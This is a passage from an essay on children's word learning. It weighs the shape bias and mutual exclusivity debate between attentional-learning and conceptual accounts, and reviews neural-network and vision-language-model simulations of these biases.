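However, the experimenter had named each object before showing its use. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a name may become linked to whatever holds the child's attention at that moment, and that children might have named objects by function if they had seen the function first. But the experimenter also repeated the use and the name before presenting each test object, so the initial order can't be the whole explanation.

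They also suggest that an unfamiliar use may be too complex an event for a child to store with a word. In support, they cite a 1995 study by Deborah Kemler Nelson in which older preschoolers named objects by function when the important part was something familiar, such as a paintbrush. In 2000, Kemler Nelson and her colleagues found that even two-year-olds extended names by function when the function was obvious enough. The 1996 experiments also had only eight to twelve children in each naming group. Their results show that children can understand a function and still ignore it when naming, but not that they always do.

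### Stories about the same object

Amy Booth and Sandra Waxman gave children information through stories instead. They summarize the experiments, which they had published the year before, in *Bringing theories of word learning in line with the evidence* (2003). Three-year-olds heard the same new noun for the same unfamiliar object, but some were told that the object "has a mommy and daddy who love it very much", and others that an astronaut had made it to do a special job on her spaceship.

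Children extended the noun by shape alone after the astronaut story, but after the family story they also required the texture to match, as children normally do with animals. Booth and Waxman then put eyes on the objects, which usually leads children to treat them as animals, and told the astronaut story. Children again extended the noun by shape alone. In 2005, Booth, Waxman and Yi Ting Huang reported similar effects of such descriptions in younger children.

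Booth and Waxman concluded that knowledge about kinds guides word learning, so Smith's "dumb attentional mechanism" can't explain it. In *Whose DAM account?*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2003) reply that they never claimed children rely on perception alone. They argue that the stories in Booth and Waxman's experiments were full of words people use for living things, and that such words can direct attention automatically, just as "This is a ___" does. The experiments showed that the stories changed children's choices, but didn't test whether the change was automatic or deliberate. Smith and colleagues add that conceptual knowledge may itself consist of learned associations. If so, the two accounts would describe the same process at different levels.

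Booth and Waxman call this "terminological sleight of hand". In their view, Smith's group had mostly studied grammatical cues, whereas a child learns from a story what sort of thing the object is. They quote Landau, Smith and Jones, who in a 1998 paper described the mechanism as "immune to influences from general world knowledge", and ask what it is immune to if stories can affect it.

Booth and Waxman are right on this point. The 1996 paper described children's selection of features as "minimally influenced by new conceptual information presented in the task", and a story about an astronaut is surely new conceptual information. Smith's mechanism could still explain both sets of results if familiarity is what matters, since children have heard "mommy" thousands of times in connection with living things but had never seen anyone keep pens in a warb. But this is a weaker claim than saying that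 general knowledge doesn't affect which features children select.

Comparisons between languages support Smith more strongly. *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, a review by Kucker, Samuelson, Smith and colleagues, reports that two-year-olds learning English extend names by shape even when the objects have eyes or shoes. They begin to require a matching texture at about three, while two-year-olds learning Japanese already require both shape and texture to match. Japanese marks the difference between living and lifeless things throughout the language, for instance by using the verb *iru* to say that an animal is somewhere and *aru* for an object.

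In another study, Yoshida and Smith attached four short pipe cleaners that could pass for limbs to objects. Japanese-speaking children who heard the verb for living things extended the names only to objects that matched in both shape and texture, while English-speaking children extended them by shape. Someone who explains the shape bias by knowledge of kinds can say that the Japanese-speaking children took the objects for animals. But if children's language affects what kind of thing they take an object to be, their knowledge of kinds depends partly on the learned cues that Smith describes.

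### Whether the task creates the bias

In *The Absence of a Shape Bias in Children's Word Learning* (2005), Cimpian and Markman raised a more radical objection, that preschoolers extend names by shape in the laboratory because experimenters make them choose between bad options. They criticized, among others, a 1994 study in which children learned a "dinosaur" word for a birthday cake and then had to apply it to a top hat, a pie or a present. Children chose the same-shaped object 62% of the time. Smith and colleagues had cited this study in 1996 as evidence that children may name by appearance even when they know the objects well.

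Cimpian and Markman suspected that the children wanted to reject the hat but didn't realize that cake and pie belong to the same category. In a similar unpublished study, 43% of the children were unwilling to choose anything, and many searched the room for something better.

They ran six experiments, each with 24 children, most of them between three and five. The children heard new words from a frog puppet's language for photographs of familiar things. In the first experiment, they had to choose between a picture of something with the same shape and a picture of something from the same broad category. They chose by shape 71% of the time when the objects had simple shapes and appeared alone. They did so 54% of the time for slightly more complex objects shown alone, and 46% of the time for either sort in its normal surroundings. None of these lower figures differed reliably from chance. In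 the second experiment, children could put their sticker on a blank sheet of paper if neither picture was right. Choices by shape then fell to chance in every condition.

The other four experiments varied how closely the same-category picture was related to the named object. If the puppet had named a hat, for example, the choices were a chocolate of the same shape and either a hat of a different shape or a shirt. The table gives averages for all the objects, using the hat as an example.

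| Same-category picture | Blank paper offered? | Chose same shape | Chose same category | Chose blank paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another hat | No | 28% | 72% | – |
| Another hat | Yes | 19% | 49% | 32% |
| A shirt | No | 74% | 26% | – |
| A shirt | Yes | 27% | 15% | 59% |

Children chose the chocolate over a shirt only if they had to choose something. They often chose the second hat even when they could decline by choosing the blank paper, so the paper wasn't simply more attractive than any picture. Cimpian and Markman conclude that children look for another thing of the same kind and sometimes can't find one. The difference between simple and complex shapes didn't reappear in the later experiments, and they attribute this to the small difference between the two sets.

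The results are good evidence that preschoolers don't think a word for a hat also applies to a hat-shaped chocolate, which contradicts Smith's 1996 suggestion about familiar objects. They are weaker evidence against the bias that appears in the novel noun generalization task, because a child who knows what hats are can recognize another hat without relying on shape. With an unfamiliar object, shape may be the best evidence available.

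Smith and Samuelson replied in 2006 to this paper and to the one by Booth, Waxman and Huang. They restated the attentional learning account, disputed how the critics interpreted the data, and attributed the debate to a deeper disagreement about whether thinking is separate from perceiving and acting. Kucker and colleagues later described attention to shape as a child's "first best guess" about a new category. Once children know a category well, such as cups, they have learned much more about it than shape and can name by other properties.

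There is strong evidence that the shape bias exists for unfamiliar solid objects. Kucker and colleagues review thirty years of studies and report that the size of a child's spoken vocabulary predicts the bias better than age does, and that late talkers and children with specific language impairment don't show the usual pattern. They admit that the samples and statistical power of the early experiments wouldn't meet today's standards. They also argue that psychologists should use conflicting results to learn how the wording, the objects and the child's vocabulary affect the outcome, instead of discarding one side as failed replications.

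This is sensible advice, but nearly every change of procedure also changes some cue, so researchers can easily find an explanation in terms of cues once they know the result. Such an explanation supports Smith's theory much more strongly when they predict beforehand which cue will matter.

### Whether words refer or only associate

In 2009, Waxman and Susan Gelman argued that associations can't explain word learning because words refer to things and aren't merely associated with them. Gelman and Waxman (2009), answering a critique by the psychologist Vladimir Sloutsky, add that word meanings include abstract ideas such as intention and cause. They also point out that infants who see several red apples take a new noun to name apples but a new adjective to name the color red. Smith could explain this difference by the cues in noun and adjective phrases, as she did with the glittery objects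 in 1992, but she would have to show that infants have had time to learn those cues.

An experiment with 18-month-olds is harder to explain on Smith's account. The infants learned a new word from a picture, and when they later had to choose between the picture and the real object, they extended the word to the object. Waxman and Gelman took this as evidence that the infants understood the word to stand for the thing in the picture. Sloutsky replied that infants have heard most nouns in the presence of solid objects, and that a short lesson can't undo that experience. He also argued that a word might begin as one more feature of an object and only later come to refer to it. Gelman and Waxman answered that he had not explained how associations alone could produce the theories that older children hold.

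Luchkina and Waxman (2021) define reference more exactly, as a link between a word, a thing and a mental representation of that thing. This link lets infants learn words for things they can't see. But retrieving a memory of an absent thing is not enough to distinguish the two views, because the model of Baldwin's bucket experiment did that too.

Research with infants gives some support to both explanations. *Meaning as mentalization* describes experiments in which three-month-olds formed a category when they heard made-up words with a set of objects, but not when they heard tones. Infants that young can't have learned that names go with categories by building up a vocabulary of nouns. However, in *The Role of Association in Early Word-Learning*, Marcus, Fernandes and Johnson (2012) found that seven-month-olds linked a moving monkey or truck to a tone as easily as to a sung syllable. By 14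 months, infants had begun to favor speech. So speech may help infants group objects very early, while its advantage in forming associations may develop later, perhaps through learning.

If associations can involve stories, grammar and memories of absent things, Smith can find some explanation for almost any single result. Her account can still be tested if she says in advance which cues children have learned. For example, an experimenter could tell children two stories with the same words. In one, the new object has a mommy and meets an astronaut who made a spaceship. In the other, the astronaut has a mommy and made the new object, which is on the spaceship. If single words direct attention, both stories should have about the same effect on how children extend the object's name. If children require matching texture only after the first story, they must have used what they learned about the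 object from the sentences. Smith could then propose that children also learn cues from word order, but she would have to show that their experience provides such cues.

Her critics also need to make more definite predictions. Sloutsky complained that they had not specified what children's early theories contain or where those theories come from, and Smith and colleagues had asked Booth and Waxman in 2003 to describe the mechanism they had in mind. Booth and Waxman did propose comparing two kinds of model. In one, seeing eyes on an object directly increases a child's attention to its texture. In the other, the eyes first lead the child to classify the object as an animal, which then directs attention to texture.

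## What machine learners show about the dispute

A theorist who builds either of the models that Booth and Waxman proposed has to state exactly what the learner starts with and what it learns from. Psychologists have mostly done this with neural networks, programs made of simple connected units whose connections change with each example. If a network acquires a shape bias from examples, simple learning can produce one, although children may acquire theirs in another way. If it fails, a network with a different design or different data may still succeed.

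### Simulations by Smith and her colleagues

Children become better at learning words in several ways during their second year. At first they confuse similar words such as "bih" and "dih", resist learning a second name for something, and need several exposures to link a word to an object. Later, one exposure is often enough. Some psychologists concluded that children suddenly realize that words are symbols. Regier, Corrigan and colleagues, in *The Emergence of Words*, built an associative model that goes through the same changes without that insight. The co-authors included Smith and Amanda Woodward, who had written on constraints in the 2000 volume.

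The model stores each word as a list of features, six for its sound and six for the thing it names, each with a value of +1 or −1. Each feature has a weight s that determines how much it counts. If a new word differs from a stored one in a single feature, the distance between them is 2√s, and the new word activates the stored one with strength e^(−distance). With made-up weights, for example, an s of 0.25 gives an activation of 0.37, which makes the two words easy to confuse, while an s of 2.25 gives only 0.05.

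Training on 75 variants of five words made the model give useful features much more weight than useless ones. After six rounds, similar-sounding words and second names were harder to learn than other words. After 60 rounds, that difference had nearly disappeared, and the model reliably learned a new word from one exposure.

The result weakens the argument that a change in children's behavior requires a new kind of learning. It has less bearing on Smith's dispute with Tomasello, because the model receives a word already paired with its referent. Regier and colleagues assume that children take whatever the speaker is attending to as the potential referent. They also acknowledge that the model would need something more to apply a shape bias only to object names.

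A similar problem arises because a child learning names has to attend to shape for solids and material for nonsolids. Colunga and Smith asked in *From the Lexicon to Expectations About Kinds* (2005) whether a network could learn both habits from individual names. Their network had a unit for each word, a set of units for an object's shape and material, and one unit each for "solid" and "nonsolid". Another layer of units lay between the words and the objects. Training strengthened the connections between units that were active together.

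In the first simulation, ten words each named solid things that shared a shape but varied in material, and ten each named nonsolid things that shared a material but varied in shape. Colunga and Smith trained the network on 100 examples of each, then tested it with a version of the novel noun generalization task. They presented an object with a new shape and material, then one object that matched it in shape and another that matched it in material. They compared the patterns these objects produced in the network's middle layer. The more similar a matching object's pattern was to the first object's, the more likely the network was to "choose" it.

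Before training, the networks had no preference. Afterward, eight of the ten favored shape for solids and material for nonsolids, and the other two acquired only one of these biases. The test shapes and materials were new, so the networks had formed a higher-order generalization.

Children's real vocabularies are less regular. "Bubble" names something nonsolid that has a characteristic shape, for example, and children know far more names for solids than for nonsolids. Colunga and Smith therefore trained networks on 24 categories with the same mix of regularities and exceptions as 149 early English nouns. All ten networks learned both biases, so the irregularity of children's vocabularies is not a good reason to doubt that children could learn the biases from the words they know.

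Nonsolid things usually form mounds and smears that look much alike, and simulated networks given this limited range of shapes favored material for nonsolids even before training. Colunga and Smith therefore predicted that young children would also favor material when nonsolids formed natural-looking smears, but not when they were molded into sharp-edged shapes. The twelve children they tested, aged 18 to 28 months, behaved as predicted.

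In another simulation, trained networks no longer favored the same-shaped object when the named object was solid and the same-shaped one was not. Twelve children between two and a half and three showed a stronger shift, reliably choosing the solid object made of the same material. These groups were small, but here the predictions were made before the children were tested.

Networks trained on English nouns alone failed in one respect by treating simply shaped solids like nonsolids, whereas English-speaking children extend names for both simple and complex solids by shape. When Colunga and Smith added the grammatical difference between "a block" and "some wood" to the training, nine of the ten networks behaved like the children, even though the test included no grammatical cues. Yoshida and Smith's training of Japanese-speaking children had a similar lasting effect.

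The networks had an easier task than children because Colunga and Smith supplied shape, material and solidity as separate inputs. Adding irrelevant information about size and location hardly changed the results, but the networks still never had to work out an object's shape from its appearance. Colunga and Smith defend their choice of inputs by citing evidence that infants are sensitive to shape, material and solidity before they learn words. They also say that the model doesn't explain how children learn their first nouns, since it received every name together with its object.

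Smith makes fairly modest claims for such models. She and Colunga wrote that it "seems highly unlikely that associative learning can explain it all". They describe a narrow view, in which a network measures the regularities in a vocabulary, but prefer a broader one, in which children may also learn the way the network does. The simulations firmly support the narrow view, while support for the broader one depends on how many predictions about children turn out to be right. Colunga and Smith also leave open whether children's concepts of object and substance consist of learned associations or originate in infants' sense of number. If they originate in the sense of number, Soja, Carey and Spelke's concepts would stand, and associative learning would explain only how children extend names.

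Memory and attention may also affect how broadly people extend a name. People who see one Dalmatian called a "fep" often apply the word to other dogs. If they see three Dalmatians given that name at once, they apply it more narrowly, as though it would be a strange coincidence for all three examples to be the same breed if the word meant "dog". But in 2011 Smith, Samuelson and two colleagues showed the three Dalmatians one after another, and people extended the word more broadly than they did after seeing one.

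Grant, Nematzadeh and Stevenson (2016), in *The Interaction of Memory and Attention in Novel Word Generalization*, reproduced both results with a model that forgets details of breed faster than general features and gives less weight to repeated pairings. An earlier model based on coincidence alone couldn't explain why timing mattered. However, Grant and her colleagues gave their model a ready-made hierarchy of animals, dogs and breeds, and chose a separate rate of forgetting for each level.

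### Shape bias in later networks

Computer scientists later began testing networks that learn from pictures. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) drew on the biases that Markman and others had proposed and looked for a shape bias in networks trained to recognize objects. Such networks typically learn from about 1,200 labeled pictures in each of 1,000 categories, whereas a child usually has a shape bias by the time she knows 50 to 100 object names.

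In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) gave small networks a version of the training that Smith and her colleagues had given toddlers in 2002. Networks trained on simple coded inputs needed three examples in each of four categories to choose the shape match for new objects 80% of the time. Networks trained on images needed more, reaching 75% after six examples in each of eight categories. Both kinds of network learned to extend familiar names before new ones, the order Smith proposed for children.

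When names went with color, Feinman and Lake's networks learned a color bias as readily as a shape bias, and from fewer examples. Toddlers are less flexible, since very similar training failed to teach them to extend names by material. The networks support Smith's claim that a general process can produce a shape bias, but they leave out whatever makes other biases harder for children to learn.

The form of the input also matters. When texture was part of the ordinary color image, untrained networks already favored shape. Feinman and Lake avoided this initial bias by supplying texture separately. Otherwise, they might have mistaken it for a learned one.

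Newer systems called vision-language models learn from pictures and text and can answer questions about an image. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave made-up names to 90 objects, some familiar, some hybrids such as a boar-toaster, and some entirely new. They then altered each object step by step and asked, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether the name still applied. They tested five models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and collected 2,400 judgments from 30 adults.

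Removing parts, adding parts and deforming the shape lowered both people's and models' ratings more than changing color or background did. So models can acquire something like a shape bias without a child's experience, though pictures alone don't guarantee it. As Tür and colleagues note, a 2019 study found that networks trained on a large set of labeled photographs favored texture over shape.

The models also extended names too far. After ten steps of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average ratings were below 3, while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6. A tendency to agree may explain part of the models' high ratings. When the researchers showed one model pairs of completely different objects, it gave 30% of them a 6.

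People were more willing to keep using the new name for an altered familiar object than for an altered unfamiliar one, by about two points at the last step. The models' results differed little between the two. Tür and colleagues suggest that people think a familiar kind of object keeps its identity when its appearance changes, while models rely mostly on visual similarity. This would support those who explain naming by knowledge of kinds. But people may just be better at recognizing a damaged chair than a damaged object they have seen once, and adults' judgments don't show how two-year-olds make theirs.

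### Mutual exclusivity in networks

Mutual exclusivity has been harder to produce. In *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*, Gandhi and Lake (2019) trained more than 400 networks on 90 words, each paired with its own object, and then presented ten new words. Ten objects had no name yet, so a network that had learned the one-to-one pattern would have chosen among those ten. None did, and almost all learned the opposite, assigning the new words to objects that already had names.

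The networks failed because an unnamed object was never the right answer during training. Any probability a network assigned to one lowered the probability of the right answer, so the networks learned never to choose unnamed objects, and thousands of additional examples didn't change this.

This result supports Markman to the extent that mutual exclusivity doesn't follow automatically from learning which word goes with which object. However, children keep meeting new things that turn out to have names, rather than going through a fixed list of objects again and again. Gandhi and Lake point out that children's experience resembles only a network's first pass through its examples.

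Other networks have since shown the bias. *Deep daxes* (2020) attributes it to a combination of learning biases and pragmatic strategies. In *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models* (2025), Oneată, Nortje and colleagues studied models that learn from spoken words paired with images. Models trained on two languages generally had a weaker bias than those trained on one. One would expect this if experience affects the bias, since a bilingual learner regularly hears two names for the same thing.

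Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025), in *MEBench*, tested vision-language models with computer-generated pictures of rooms containing familiar toys and one strange object. They asked "Where is the dax?" and counted only the cases in which the model had recognized the familiar toys. With one familiar toy in the room, the best model, CogVLM, chose the strange object about 74% of the time when it chose either object. With two, the figure fell to about 53%. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave no location for the strange object nearly 90% of the time, so its score partly reflects a tendency not to answer.

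Thai and colleagues conclude that the models have a weak bias that declines sharply as scenes become more complex. Part of the decline would occur even if the models were guessing, because a guessing model chooses the strange object half the time when there are two objects and a third of the time when there are three. On the benchmark's scale from −1 to 1, a guessing model's score would fall by 0.33, while the tested models' scores fell by an average of 0.46. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

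### Practice at learning words

Smith's title, "Learning How to Learn Words", could also describe a recent way of training language models. In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) picked out 7,790 of the less common words in transcripts of speech to children. For each lesson, they took five sentences containing one of these words, such as "ski", and replaced the word with a placeholder. The model had to predict each sentence from the ones before it. Because the placeholder was the same for every word, the model couldn't succeed by memorizing it and had to use the earlier sentences.

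The researchers then tested words that had not appeared in training. Given four example sentences for each of four new words, the model had to decide which word belonged in a further sentence. It was right 72% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Its training text was roughly as long as what a child hears in a year. Llama-3 8B, a much larger model trained on far more text, scored 71%.

Wang and colleagues infer that people may become efficient language learners through practice on many learning tasks, without strict built-in biases. Their conclusion resembles Smith's higher-order generalization, in which learning many names helps in learning the next one.

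The improvement comes about differently in the two cases. In Smith's account, children learn names for particular things and get better at word learning as a by-product. Wang and colleagues designed every lesson to train word learning itself. They also gathered the sentences for each word from across the transcripts, whereas a child may hear "ski" once and not again for weeks.

The two learners also differ in what they acquire. Smith's child attends to the shapes of objects, but this model has no objects to attend to. The model's connections stay fixed during the test, so it can use the new word only while the example sentences are in its input, whereas in Smith's theory each new name changes the learner. The results make it more plausible that practice can replace some built-in assumptions about words, but they can't show that children's practice with names has this effect.

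### Who picks out the referent

Tomasello or Akhtar could accept nearly all of these results and reply that people had already done the social part of the task. Someone who writes a caption has looked at the picture and decided what to mention. A parent in a transcript chose each sentence to tell a child something. In Colunga and Smith's simulations, the researchers paired each name with its object, and Tür and colleagues specified which object the new name was for. The models then had to extend the name to other things, which is a different problem from finding out what a speaker means.

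This reply strongly counters any claim that machines have shown word learning to need no social understanding, but it doesn't show that the learner, rather than the people around them, must have that understanding. If other people reliably make words and things occur together, a learner could benefit from their intentions without representing them. Parents do much of this when they name what a toddler is already holding. But in Akhtar and Tomasello's barn study, nobody showed the child the object when naming it.

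Recordings from cameras worn on children's heads give models a problem closer to the one a child faces. In 2024, Vong, Lake and two colleagues trained a model on recordings from a single child. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) uses models to examine how well what infants see matches what they hear. These recordings still contain the results of social behavior, since the camera points wherever the child turned and the parents often talked about what the child was attending to. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) recommends that models learning from such video use gaze, pointing and joint attention to find what speech refers to. It also points out that people often talk about things that have just happened or are about to happen, much as the social-pragmatic account emphasizes.

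Vision-language models have had trouble telling what a person is looking at. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, photographed a person at a table looking at one of several objects and asked models which one it was. With four objects, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 31% of the time, against 25% for guessing. People were right 76% of the time with similar photographs. When the head and eyes pointed toward different objects, GPT-5.2 chose the one in front of the head more often than the one the person was looking at.

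Zhang and colleagues think the training data are the main cause, because pictures on the internet seldom require a viewer to study someone's eyes. In support, they trained a specialized gaze model further on their own photographs. Its accuracy when head and eyes pointed in different directions rose from 16% to 34%. If they are right, a general learner can acquire gaze following from suitable experience, as Smith would expect.

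GPT-5.2 can name everyday objects without reading gaze well, so a system can learn a large vocabulary from human-made data without this skill. A toddler has no captions, though, and may still need it. Even perfect gaze-following wouldn't be enough to pass Nurmsoo and Bloom's "Where's the spoodle?" test, in which the speaker meant the object she couldn't see. Researchers could give a model that test with new wordings and arrangements, so that it couldn't rely on the published study. Success would show that training on human data can produce the right choice, but researchers would still have to find out whether the model had represented what the speaker could see or had only learned a cue in the wording.
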